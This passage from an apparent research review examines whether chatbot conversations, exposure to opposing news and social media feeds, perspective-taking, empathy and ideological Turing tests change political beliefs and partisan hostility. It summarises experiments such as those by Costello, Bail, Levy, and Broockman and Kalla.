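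Costello and colleagues recruited paid survey-takers who were willing to write about their beliefs, and they acknowledge that committed activists might react differently. Conspiracy theories are also easier for the model to argue against than positions on values or on forecasts that nobody can check yet, because the evidence tends to lie heavily on one side. After talking with the model, participants became more willing to ignore or unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their beliefs moved away from those of other believers, and there is no sign that they felt any kinder toward them.

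The researchers also left open whether a model would be as good at arguing for falsehoods. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites later work, some of it by Costello, as evidence that chatbots can also promote conspiracy beliefs. If that is right, the success of such conversations is weak evidence that the person has reached the truth.

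### Does the dialogue matter?

Costello and colleagues suggested that earlier attempts at persuasion had failed because they did not address each person's particular evidence. They did not test this directly, since nobody in their experiments read a fixed text against the theory. Argyle and colleagues did make such a comparison, on policy. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans, and another with 1,819 on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

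- a single generic message;
- a single message adapted to the person's background and politics;
- a six-turn argument;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the model asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change.

Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message, the adapted message and the six-turn argument worked about equally well, and the interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on views about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the interview best. They estimate that they would have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points. They caution that longer or repeated conversations, or a human partner, might produce different results. Their adapted messages also drew on demographic and political traits, which is cruder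 than answering the reasons someone has just typed.

Participants also reported whether they saw people who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, people who had moved toward the other side's position thought no better of those who held it. Respect rose only after the six-turn conversations about schools, in which the model's case often included arguments for tolerance.

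In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used chatbots to try to move everybody toward the middle, with one set of arguments for people on the left and another for people on the right. This avoids the limit of parallel updating, because the two sides no longer receive the same message. His first experiment, with 811 Americans, concerned support for Ukraine in its war with Russia. Polarization fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group. The effect was still detectable a month later in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study, which about 70 percent of participants took. Participants also reported understanding people with other views better, though most measures of hostility barely changed.

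The 20-point figure is hard to interpret because the control group also talked to a chatbot about Ukraine, which Walter had told to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinions. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from the control group hardening its views. His second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a person from the opposing side, who earned a $1 bonus for success, and with a plain list of the same arguments. All three reduced polarization by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them. This agrees with what Argyle and colleagues found, although Walter measured the change from people's own earlier answers because every group received persuasion. When participants divided a dollar between themselves and someone with the opposite opinion, none of the treatments made them significantly more generous.

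Walter's definition of success is also somewhat questionable. He treats the midpoint of each scale as the unpolarized opinion, which for Ukraine meant keeping support at its current level. That isn't necessarily the best-justified policy, and if a chatbot steers people to the middle, they may converge without learning anything.

### What happens when people distrust the source

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether a chatbot can still persuade people who see it as a political opponent. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model had learned from sources skewed toward the party they opposed. The strongest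 version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Participants who saw no warning lowered their agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the strongest warning lowered it by 0.86, or 28 percent less. The share who abandoned the belief altogether was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the strongest one. The transcripts show that the warning led people to write more and argue back more, rather than tune out, as the theory of motivated reasoning predicts.

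The unwarned group is the closest thing here to a 2026 replication of the result on conspiracy theories, with a newer model and a different kind of belief, and it supports the claim that these conversations change minds. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because DiGiuseppe and Robison chose participants who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and all of them talked to the model about it. Some would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. The researchers also measured the change straight afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether it lasts. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound, because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

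Even with the strongest warning, people still moved toward the economists on average, so partisan suspicion reduced the argument's effect without reversing it. But the warning also made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Costello and colleagues expect few committed believers to choose to argue with a chatbot. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the message and paid people to read it, whereas outside a study people can stop reading whenever they want.

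## What happens when people follow the other side's posts and news?

Outside experiments, people usually encounter opposing views over weeks, in a feed or on television, mixed with jokes, insults and news, rather than as a single argument. Several research teams have tried to study this by changing what people see for days or months. People often cite the best known of these studies, a Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, as proof that exposure to the other side's views worsens polarization.

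### The Twitter experiment, step by step

In October 2017 a survey firm recruited self-identified Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans rated their agreement with ten policy statements, and Bail and colleagues combined each person's answers into a score from liberal to conservative. A week later they randomly chose people from each party and offered them the chance to follow a Twitter bot. The delay made the offer seem unrelated to the survey, so that participants would be less likely to guess what the researchers were testing.

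Bail and colleagues offered people $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month. They told people that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Republicans got a liberal bot and Democrats a conservative one. Each bot picked its messages at random from a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups. The researchers sorted the accounts into liberal and conservative by looking at who followed whom, assuming that people mostly follow accounts that share their politics.

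Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the bot's messages. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day. The researchers deleted the pictures just before each survey, so only people who had looked at the feed that week could name the animal. About 65 percent of the Democrats and 57 percent of the Republicans who got the offer accepted it. Roughly 62 percent of those who followed a bot could answer the questions about its messages, and half could name the animal.

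At the end of the month, everyone rated the same ten statements again. In the table, a positive number means a shift in the conservative direction on the seven-point scale, and the brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got the offer | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Those who followed the bot all month | +0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |
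| Those who answered some of the questions correctly | +0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) |
| Those who answered all of them correctly | +0.60 (0.14 to 1.06) | −0.14 (−0.51 to 0.23) |

Bail and colleagues chart their confidence intervals without printing the numbers, but readers can approximate them from the published estimates and t-statistics. A t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so an estimate of 0.12 with a t-statistic of 2.68 implies a standard error of about 0.045. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

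The Republican figures grow with each row, but most of that growth comes from the same division as in the newsletter example. Of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, 121 (38 percent) answered some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 gives 0.31. The t-statistics hardly change from row to row (2.68, 2.73, 2.73 and 2.53), as expected if the rows mostly rescale a single result. The 0.60 in the last row comes from only 53 people and may be inflated in the same way as the 15-point newsletter estimate, so 0.12 is the safest figure to quote.

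### Does the experiment show that exposure backfires?

Bail and colleagues warn against concluding that opposing views will increase polarization in every setting. Their result for Republicans is unlikely to be a fluke, since a difference that large would appear less than one time in a hundred if the bot had no effect. But the effect is small, about the same as if one Republican in eight had moved a full point on the scale and the rest had not moved.

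Democrats shifted away from the bot's messages by 0.02, a sixth of the Republicans' 0.12, and the interval for Democrats includes zero. Bail and colleagues had predicted a stronger backfire among conservatives than among liberals, and many readers took the result as confirmation. The evidence for a difference between the parties is weaker than it appears, because a significant result for one party and an insignificant result for the other do not establish that the two differ. The difference between the shifts is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.045² + 0.026²), or about 0.052, so its interval runs from roughly zero to 0.20. Republicans probably did react more strongly, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

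It is also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. The liberal bot retweeted politicians and opinion leaders, whom earlier research had found to be much more polarized than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues suggest that resentment of elites may have made the backfire worse. They also could not rule out that Republicans became more conservative because they saw more politics of any kind, or because the liberal bot retweeted more women and members of ethnic minorities. Adding a group that followed a bot from its own side would have tested whether seeing more politics was the cause.

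Bail and colleagues report results only for policy positions. They give no estimate of whether Republicans came to dislike Democrats more, so the experiment is not evidence that opposing posts increase partisan hatred. They also report no later survey, so it is unclear whether the shift lasted beyond the month.

### Opposing news outlets on Facebook

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tried a gentler approach with a much larger sample. In February and March 2018, he recruited American Facebook users through ads, and 37,494 completed a first survey. Near the end of it, he offered a random third of them subscriptions to up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and another third subscriptions to up to four liberal ones, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. The rest got no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe or read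 anything, and after the first survey Facebook's algorithm determined which posts people saw.

Among people offered subscriptions, 59 percent subscribed to at least one outlet when the outlets matched their politics, compared with 48 percent when they did not. Levy tracked a smaller group through a browser extension and found that offering subscriptions to opposing outlets added about 31 posts from those outlets over two weeks, in feeds that held more than 2,300 posts in total. People read some of these posts, and their visits to the opposing outlets' websites rose from an average of 1.70 to about 3.04 in that time.

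Two months after the offer, 17,635 people answered a second survey, which measured partisan animosity as the difference between a person's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party. The gap was 0.58 points smaller among people who got the opposing offer than among those who got the matching one, and 0.96 points smaller for those who actually subscribed. By the same measure, animosity in the United States rose 3.8 to 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included. The effect is tiny, though the treatment was tiny too. Most of the effect came from warmer feelings toward the opposing party rather than cooler feelings toward people's own.

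Political opinions did not change. Levy combined answers to 20 questions about current issues and politicians, and people given the liberal offer differed from people given the conservative one by 0.005 standard deviations. He also found no sign that some people's views had hardened while others' had softened, which could have produced an average near zero.

Levy shows fairly well that opposing news leaves people less hostile than news from their own side does. It is more doubtful that opposing news leaves them less hostile than no new subscription would. In the group that got no offer, 48 percent answered the second survey, against 45 percent in the other two groups, and when Levy allowed for the largest bias this difference could have caused, he could not rule out an effect of zero. He reported the same main findings when the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2021.

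Levy tested two explanations for why people would feel warmer toward a party without agreeing with it more. Participants might have learned new facts, or they might have discovered that the other party was less extreme than they had thought. He found little evidence for either. The largest change was on a question about how hard people find it to see things from the other party's point of view, so Levy suggests that participants learned why the other party holds its positions. He models a political opinion as a weighted average of several beliefs, which each party weights differently.

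In an invented example, a woman scores a new tariff from 0 to 10 on how good it is for jobs and for prices. She gives it 8 for jobs and 5 for prices. Jobs matter most to her, so she gives them a weight of 0.9 and prices 0.1, which makes her overall score 7.7. An article from an opposing outlet then persuades her that the tariff will make food much more expensive, and she lowers the price score to 1. Her overall score falls only to 7.3, so she still supports the tariff. Somebody who gave the same scores but weighted prices at 0.7 and jobs at 0.3 would have gone from 5.9 to 3.1. She can now see how a reasonable person who shares all her beliefs about the tariff, but cares more about prices, could oppose it.

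In Levy's experiment, people who subscribed to opposing outlets saw fewer posts from them than people who subscribed to matching outlets saw from theirs. The largest cause was Facebook's algorithm, ahead of people's own reluctance to subscribe. Levy estimated that a feed split equally between matching and opposing news would narrow the warmth gap by about 4 points. This estimate is much less certain than his main result because it relies on the small group with the browser extension.

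### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In 2020, Broockman and Kalla, who had run the Miami canvassing experiment, used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative cable channel, and almost no CNN, which leans the other way. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), people in this group said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent identified as Republicans.

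Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they asked people which prime-time hours they would be willing to spend watching CNN for pay, then drew lots only among those who were willing. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people earned $15 an hour for watching CNN and 459 were not paid. The paid group also had to pass surprise quizzes about the programs, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. From August 31 to September 25, they watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, or roughly 23 hours in total.

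Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers were less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots, and they were more supportive of voting by mail. They were also less likely to believe that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID at its rallies, or that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. But their votes in the presidential election did not detectably change. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that most of their views on policing, climate change and race did not change either.

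These viewers moved toward CNN's side, the opposite of a backfire, even though they had strong opinions and had spent years hearing Trump attack CNN. Broockman and Kalla attribute the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which networks leave out facts that embarrass their own side. For example, Fox said almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, and CNN covered the agreements Trump had helped arrange between Israel and several Arab states much less than Fox did. Motivated reasoning may be weaker when a message is mostly news to people, since they have no objections ready.

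The paid viewers did not become less hostile toward the other side. They trusted Trump less, but they did not trust Biden more or think better of CNN. In Levy's experiment, people had warmed toward the other party instead of cooling toward their own. A researcher who measured polarization as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties would record a decrease in both cases.

Two months later, most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they had been. Broockman and Kalla had money for only one treatment group, and they chose Fox viewers under a Republican president because they wanted to know whether viewers were hearing about a sitting president's mistakes. CNN viewers might respond differently to a month of Fox. Truth or Fiction points out that Broockman and Kalla did not tell the paid group to avoid Fox, so some may have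 watched both channels. Broockman and Kalla published the study in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

### Extreme sites and quieter echo chambers

If opposing views backfire, the effect should be easiest to find when the source is extreme. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2023) tested this by sending liberals to Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Every other day for twelve days, participants picked a political article from one of these sites, pasted its address into a survey and wrote a short reaction. Between 65 and 70 percent of the treatment group completed each of the six surveys properly. According to browsing records, they spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each article,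 compared with 40 seconds for an ordinary visit to a news page.

Afterwards, Casas and colleagues compared 505 treated people with 279 untreated ones. They found no hardening of positions on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration or Trump's presidency, even among people with strong party loyalties. Warmth toward the other party did not change either. Treated people became a little colder toward those who disagreed with them on immigration, and more likely to call people with opposing views on the economy stupid, but these effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Participants also wrote about the articles, and they rated the sites near the middle of a seven-point scale of extremity.

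Casas and colleagues' result is evidence against a large backfire, but they could have missed a small one. In a simple comparison of 505 people with 279, the margin of error is about 0.15 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's earlier answers narrows it, but perhaps not enough to detect a shift of 0.11, which is what Bail and colleagues found among Republicans who got the offer.

In an experiment that Guess and others published in 2021, people made Fox News or the liberal HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, followed the outlet on Facebook and subscribed to its newsletters. This also had no polarizing effect.

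All of these experiments added material from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues, working with Facebook's owner, Meta, instead reduced material from people's own side (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). During the 2020 election campaign, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. As a result, these users saw more posts from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable change on eight measures they had registered in advance, including partisan animosity and ideological extremity.

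This makes Levy's estimate for a balanced feed look optimistic. If a fully balanced feed could narrow the warmth gap by 4 points, a change as big as cutting content from one's own side by a third should have had some detectable effect in so large a sample. Both studies can still be right, since a feed can lose like-minded posts without gaining much news from the other side, and people were probably less likely to warm to their opponents in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

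### Why do the results differ?

The findings seem to conflict partly because Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy's main finding concerned feelings. But Levy also measured political opinions, as did Casas and colleagues, and neither study found a backfire. Among these studies, the only backfire on policy positions was among the Republicans on Twitter in Bail and colleagues' study.

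The bots also sent far more opposing material, about 700 messages in a month at 24 a day. Casas and colleagues acknowledge that their own six articles were a weak treatment in comparison. Some people may tolerate an occasional opposing article but become irritated by a constant stream of opposing posts. The amount of exposure is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because viewers in the CNN experiment watched 23 hours of television and moved in the opposite direction.

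Levy's explanation is that his participants could opt out. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," he told the American Economic Association. A conservative who gets upset by MSNBC would not have subscribed, so Levy's results come from people who could tolerate such outlets. Bail and colleagues did not tell people what the bots would post, paid them to keep following, and, according to Levy, asked them to turn off the algorithm that might have hidden the messages. The CNN viewers, like Levy's participants, had agreed to the channel, and they did so before Broockman and Kalla randomly chose who would watch it.

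If Levy is right, opposing news has a positive effect on people who choose to read it, and perhaps a negative one on people whom someone else pays or pushes to read it. Casas and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They invited people to a study "on the quality of news" without revealing its purpose, then sent them to sites that few would have chosen, and still found no backfire. But participants could pick which article to read, and may have avoided the most irritating ones.

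The source of the posts may also explain why the Twitter and Facebook experiments had different results. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares the two and notes that Levy's Facebook experiment used news outlets instead of opinion leaders. Politicians usually post to win, and readers may treat their posts that way. A news story, even a slanted one, often contains something readers did not know. This explanation fits what happened with CNN, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to hear the same claims from either a senator or a newspaper. The Twitter bots also retweeted media organizations, so comparing the two experiments does not fully separate the effects of opinion leaders from those of news outlets.

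In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020), Yang, Qureshi and Zaman tested whether the order of messages matters. They used bots to reach Twitter users who had expressed opposition to immigration. One bot posted only messages in favor of immigration. Another began by posting against it, as the users did, and gradually added more messages in favor, a method called pacing and leading. Some bots also "liked" the users' posts. The researchers measured backfire by how often users wrote extreme anti-immigration language afterwards. The gradual approach combined with likes worked best. Users whose bot argued for immigration from the start and liked their posts used extreme language most often, and more often than the control group.

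Friendliness from a stranger who openly disagreed did not help and may have hurt. Agreeing first did help, but it raises an ethical problem because the bot pretended to share users' views in order to change them. The experiment also does not show what users privately believed, because people can tone down their language without changing their minds. The researchers say the findings have many limitations.

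Researchers can isolate the effect of tone more easily if they keep the topic and platform the same and change only the amount of hostility. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). For ten days, they used a large language model to find posts in 1,256 participants' feeds that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down as people scrolled. They did not need the company's cooperation because their method rearranges the feed after the platform delivers it.

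Changing how much hostile content people saw over ten days shifted their feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point thermometer. The researchers detected no difference between the parties, whereas Bail and colleagues found one in policy views. The shift was larger than the 0.58 points Levy found over two months, although Levy's measure also includes how people feel about their own party.

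But Piccardi and colleagues did not sort posts by side, so an angry post by a Democrat about Republicans counts as hostile whether a Democrat or a Republican is reading it. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that seeing contempt in a feed, including from one's own side, increases dislike. It does not show that a polite message from the other side helps. The result may also help explain why swapping one source for another has had such small effects, because both sides' posts can be hostile.

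How long the effects last seems to depend on whether people keep seeing the new material. The Fox viewers' opinions reverted along with their viewing habits. Levy could still detect warmer feelings after two months, but most subscribers had no reason to unsubscribe, so they were still getting the posts. The posts' influence on which news sites people visited declined over the first six weeks but was still detectable after twelve. By contrast, the effect of the chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories lasted two months after a single session.

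## Does imagining or stating the other side's view make people more open to it?

The bots, news outlets and television channels in those experiments showed people the other side's words. Perspective-taking asks people to work out the other side's point of view themselves. It is inexpensive and doesn't require an opponent to be present, and politicians and commentators often recommend it as a cure for polarization. Psychologists have good evidence that it can lead people to judge members of other groups less harshly. The evidence that it changes people's positions is mixed, and the results depend on whom they imagine.

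### The instruction

Experiments usually prompt perspective-taking with a sentence or two of instruction. Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-Taking*, showed students a photograph of an elderly man and asked them to write about a day in his life. They told one group to imagine the day as if they were the man, told a second to avoid stereotypes, and gave a third no special instruction. Students who took the man's perspective showed less stereotyping than the third group, both in their writing and on a task designed to detect associations they weren't aware of.

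In a second experiment, perspective-taking also made people's descriptions of themselves and of the elderly overlap more. A third experiment used groups that the experimenters had just created on a trivial basis, so nobody had any history with the other group. Perspective-taking reduced favoritism by raising people's ratings of the other group, not by lowering their ratings of their own.

The overlap suggests that people use their own traits to imagine what a stranger is like. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so they come to think better of the stranger without learning anything about him. They may also draw on stereotypes about his group. In *Perspective-takers behave more stereotypically*, people did better on an analytic task after taking a professor's perspective and worse after taking a cheerleader's. Someone who imagines a member of the opposing party can draw on the same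 two sources, himself and his idea of what such people are like.

The old man in the photograph was also an easy case because he wasn't arguing for anything. A participant may feel warmer toward a political opponent and still find the opponent's opinion absurd.

### Arguing the opponent's case

Self-persuasion targets an opinion directly by having people come up with arguments against their own view. Zakary Tormala, a psychologist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives the example of asking someone who opposes stricter gun laws to think of reasons such laws might be reasonable. This tends to make people more receptive to the other position. It seems natural to combine self-persuasion with perspective-taking by asking people to argue as an opponent would.

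Rhia Catapano, Tormala and Derek Rucker published three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people in 2019. They asked participants to come up with arguments for a view they opposed, and asked some of them to do so from the perspective of someone who held it. Those who took the opponent's perspective were less receptive to the opposing view and changed their attitudes less than those who didn't. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes the two techniques as effective separately but not together.

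Catapano and her colleagues attribute this to a clash of values. Suppose a gun owner, Dan, opposes stricter laws and cares most about independence and protecting his family. If asked for any reason to support such laws, he might write that compulsory gun safes would stop a burglar from arming himself with Dan's rifle. He can take that argument seriously because he already wants to protect his family. If asked to write as a gun-control campaigner, he is more likely to argue that private citizens shouldn't have that much power. That may be what a campaigner would say, but it conflicts with the independence Dan values, so it gives him no reason to change his mind.

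If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink when the imagined opponent shares the participant's values and disagrees only on the issue. The researchers found that it did. According to a summary of the work by the Institute for Public Relations, the arguments people generate in that case fit their own values and are easier for them to accept. Dan would do better to imagine another hunter who had come to favor gun safes than a campaigner from the city.

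Catapano and her colleagues compared two ways of arguing the other side's case and found that one changed minds less than the other. They call this a backfire effect, but it is milder than one in which people move away from the position they argue for. It doesn't mean people would have been closer to the opposing view had they done nothing.

However, Tuller and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing the other side*, reported that writing from an opponent's perspective could make people's attitudes less extreme, particularly when they had met the opponent in person. This may be because someone they have met is harder to caricature. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* notes that people may become more entrenched when they see the other perspective as a competitor's.

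Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had participants compete openly in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. They randomly assigned 203 people, mostly students, to defend either their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue, such as a proposed abortion law. Some prepared arguments for 25 minutes and then debated an anonymous partner by text chat, while others only wrote a statement. Other participants later judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. To win the main bonus, a participant had to do well on both counts.

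The table gives the difference between people who argued the opposite side and people who argued their own, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A positive number means that arguing the opposite side moved people more toward that side, or made them warmer toward someone who disagreed with them.

| | Right afterwards | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Position, writing | 0.78 (0.37 to 1.19) | 0.78 (0.27 to 1.29) |
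| Position, debate | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.66) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.50) |
| Warmth, writing | 0.55 (0.05 to 1.06) | −0.15 (−0.84 to 0.53) |
| Warmth, debate | 0.11 (−0.18 to 0.39) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.56) |

People who wrote in favor of the other side moved a long way toward its view and still held their new position weeks later. These effects are several times larger than most in persuasion research, and they call for caution because only 52 people took part in the writing sessions and the intervals are wide. The researchers also asked for participants' opinions again right after a session spent defending a position. That may have affected their immediate answers, but it can hardly explain those given a month later.

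Gamba and colleagues also conclude that debating from the other side produces lasting warmth, though their experiment doesn't establish this. People who argued the other side were 0.37 standard deviations warmer at the follow-up than before the experiment, but people who debated for their own side had also warmed a little, and the difference between the two groups could easily be zero. The experiment also can't establish whether debating works better than writing, because the researchers ran all the debate sessions before the writing sessions instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other.

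The results may be compatible with those of Catapano and her colleagues, even though Gamba's participants had every incentive to sound like genuine opponents and still changed their views. Gamba and colleagues compared arguing the other side with arguing one's own, whereas everyone in Catapano's comparison argued the other side. Arguing against their own view may well move people, and move them further when they can do it in their own terms.

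Lala Muradova argues in *Seeing the Other Side?* (2020) that perspective-taking helps explain why people can reach more reflective judgments when they discuss policy with other citizens and hear their views at first hand. An analysis of survey data from the Irish Citizens' Assembly, a body of ordinary citizens that met from 2016 to 2018, linked habitually seeing things from other people's point of view to more reflective political judgment. When the analysis accounted for gender, however, the link held only for women. The evidence is also correlational, so reflective people may simply be better at taking other perspectives. Muradova's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning Across the Divide*, adds a laboratory experiment in which discussion led to less biased thinking, apparently by prompting empathy for the other side.

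In this research, reflection means being willing to second-guess one's earlier views in light of opposing ones. A person can do that thoroughly and still decide that the original view was right. Muradova considers that successful deliberation, though someone who hopes for agreement might call it a failure.

### Does imagining make people more accurate?

Imagining the other side's perspective may not help people predict what their opponents think. In 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining their perspective did not. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth, and predicting a spouse's preferences. If anything, telling participants to adopt the other person's perspective slightly lowered their overall accuracy, and it sometimes raised their confidence.

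These tasks are fairly different from understanding political opponents. Reading a smile depends on noticing a muscle around the eye, which sympathy doesn't help with. Predicting a spouse's opinions is closer to the political case, but imagining the spouse's perspective didn't help there either, even though people had years of information to use. There is little reason to expect imagining the other side's view to help more when people hardly know anyone in the other party.

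People don't seem to notice the advantage of asking, which canvassers rely on when they get voters to talk about their own lives. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people read one another's minds, concludes that people trying to understand someone else mostly can't tell when their method is working. That may explain why perspective-taking is still well regarded, since it can feel like understanding whether or not the guess is right.

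### Can empathy make partisans more hostile?

Empathy includes both perspective-taking and empathic concern, which is sympathy for someone in trouble. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) argue in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* that people feel this sympathy mostly for their own group, so more of it can deepen hostility between parties.

In a nationally representative American survey, people who scored high on empathic concern, a scale of tender feelings, favored their own party more, although they were also less likely to avoid contact with the other one. A follow-up experiment varied which party's supporters the participants were reacting to. Those high in empathic concern showed more partisan bias in what they were willing to tolerate and in schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune.

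Sympathy for a victim can turn into anger at whoever seems responsible, and partisans usually think that is the other party. A voter who is upset by stories of families losing their health insurance may hate the politicians who voted for the cuts more than a less sympathetic voter does. This would account for both findings in the survey, since the same voter may still be willing to talk to a neighbor from the other party.

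However, Simas and colleagues could only measure how empathic people already were, and more empathic people may differ from others in many other ways, including how much they care about politics. *Empathic concern and perspective taking have opposite effects on affective polarization* revisited the question with American and Dutch data and separated the two kinds of empathy. It concluded that empathic concern probably increases affective polarization and that perspective-taking may reduce it.

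Empathy may also work differently in the two American parties. In *Screw Those Guys*, Allamong and Peterson (2020) asked people about someone who might lose health insurance if Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act, a law passed by Democrats. Greater empathic ability was associated with warmer feelings among Democrats and cooler ones among Republicans, and the difference was larger when the person belonged to the other party. This is hard to generalize because, for Republicans, sympathy for the person conflicted with their own party's policy. A story about a small business struggling with regulation might have produced a different result.

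Santos, Voelkel, Willer and Zaki (2022) studied whether people think it is useful to try to understand political opponents, rather than how much empathy they have. They ran four studies with 4,748 participants. In the first two, which were correlational, people who thought such empathy was useful had more politically mixed friendships and were less divided from the other side. In the third, according to Stanford News (2022), some participants read arguments that such empathy is useful, others read arguments that it isn't, and a control group read neither. Those who read the favorable arguments wanted more cooperation between the parties and felt less animosity than those who read the unfavorable ones.

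That comparison has the same weakness as Walter's experiment on Ukraine, since part of the difference may come from people becoming more hostile after being told that empathy is a weakness. The researchers' last study, on gun control, measured the effect on other people. Among 2,098 Democrats and Republicans, those persuaded that empathy is useful communicated in ways that left members of the other party less hostile and closer to them on the issue. Trying to understand opponents may therefore help a person argue with them better, even if her own mind doesn't change.

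The two findings are compatible, because Simas and colleagues measured how readily people feel concern, while Santos and colleagues changed whether people think it worthwhile to understand an opponent. Someone could feel concern readily and still see little value in understanding opponents. It is not known how long the effect found by Santos and colleagues lasts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathizing With the Opposition May Make You More Politically Persuasive*. A follow-up by Santos, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans’ support for democracy*, extended the idea beyond hostility, to undemocratic practices such as voter suppression.

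### The ideological Turing test

In the original Turing test, a judge talks with a computer and a human and tries to tell which is which. An ideological Turing test measures whether someone can state an opponent's view well enough to pass for a person who holds it.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011) after Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suspected that the reverse was true among academics, because economics students have to learn Krugman's views but can graduate without learning Caplan's. He suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan added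 that the test should compare only people in the same line of work, so an economist should not be compared with a talk-show host.

Econlib also describes a 1972 experiment that used the idea before it had its current name. Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical member of each camp would endorse. Hawks rejected more of the hawkish statements written by doves than of those written by other hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dovish statements written by hawks.

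In an early attempt at Caplan's version, a libertarian contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy wrote out liberal arguments, and most readers thought the imitation was poor. He observes in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that they already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. For a fair test, judges must see genuine and imitated statements mixed together, without names.

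*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) turned the idea into a standard measure. The researchers recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 on each side of three disputes: Brexit, COVID vaccines and veganism. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might offer. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

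The researchers judged each imitated reason by two standards. It passed the absolute standard if a genuine holder of the view agreed or strongly agreed with it (a rating of 6 or 7). It passed the relative standard if its rating at least matched the average for reasons written by real holders of the view, rounded to the nearest whole point. On Brexit, 64 percent of the imitations by Leavers and 66 percent of those by Remainers passed the relative standard. On vaccines, 54 percent passed on both sides.

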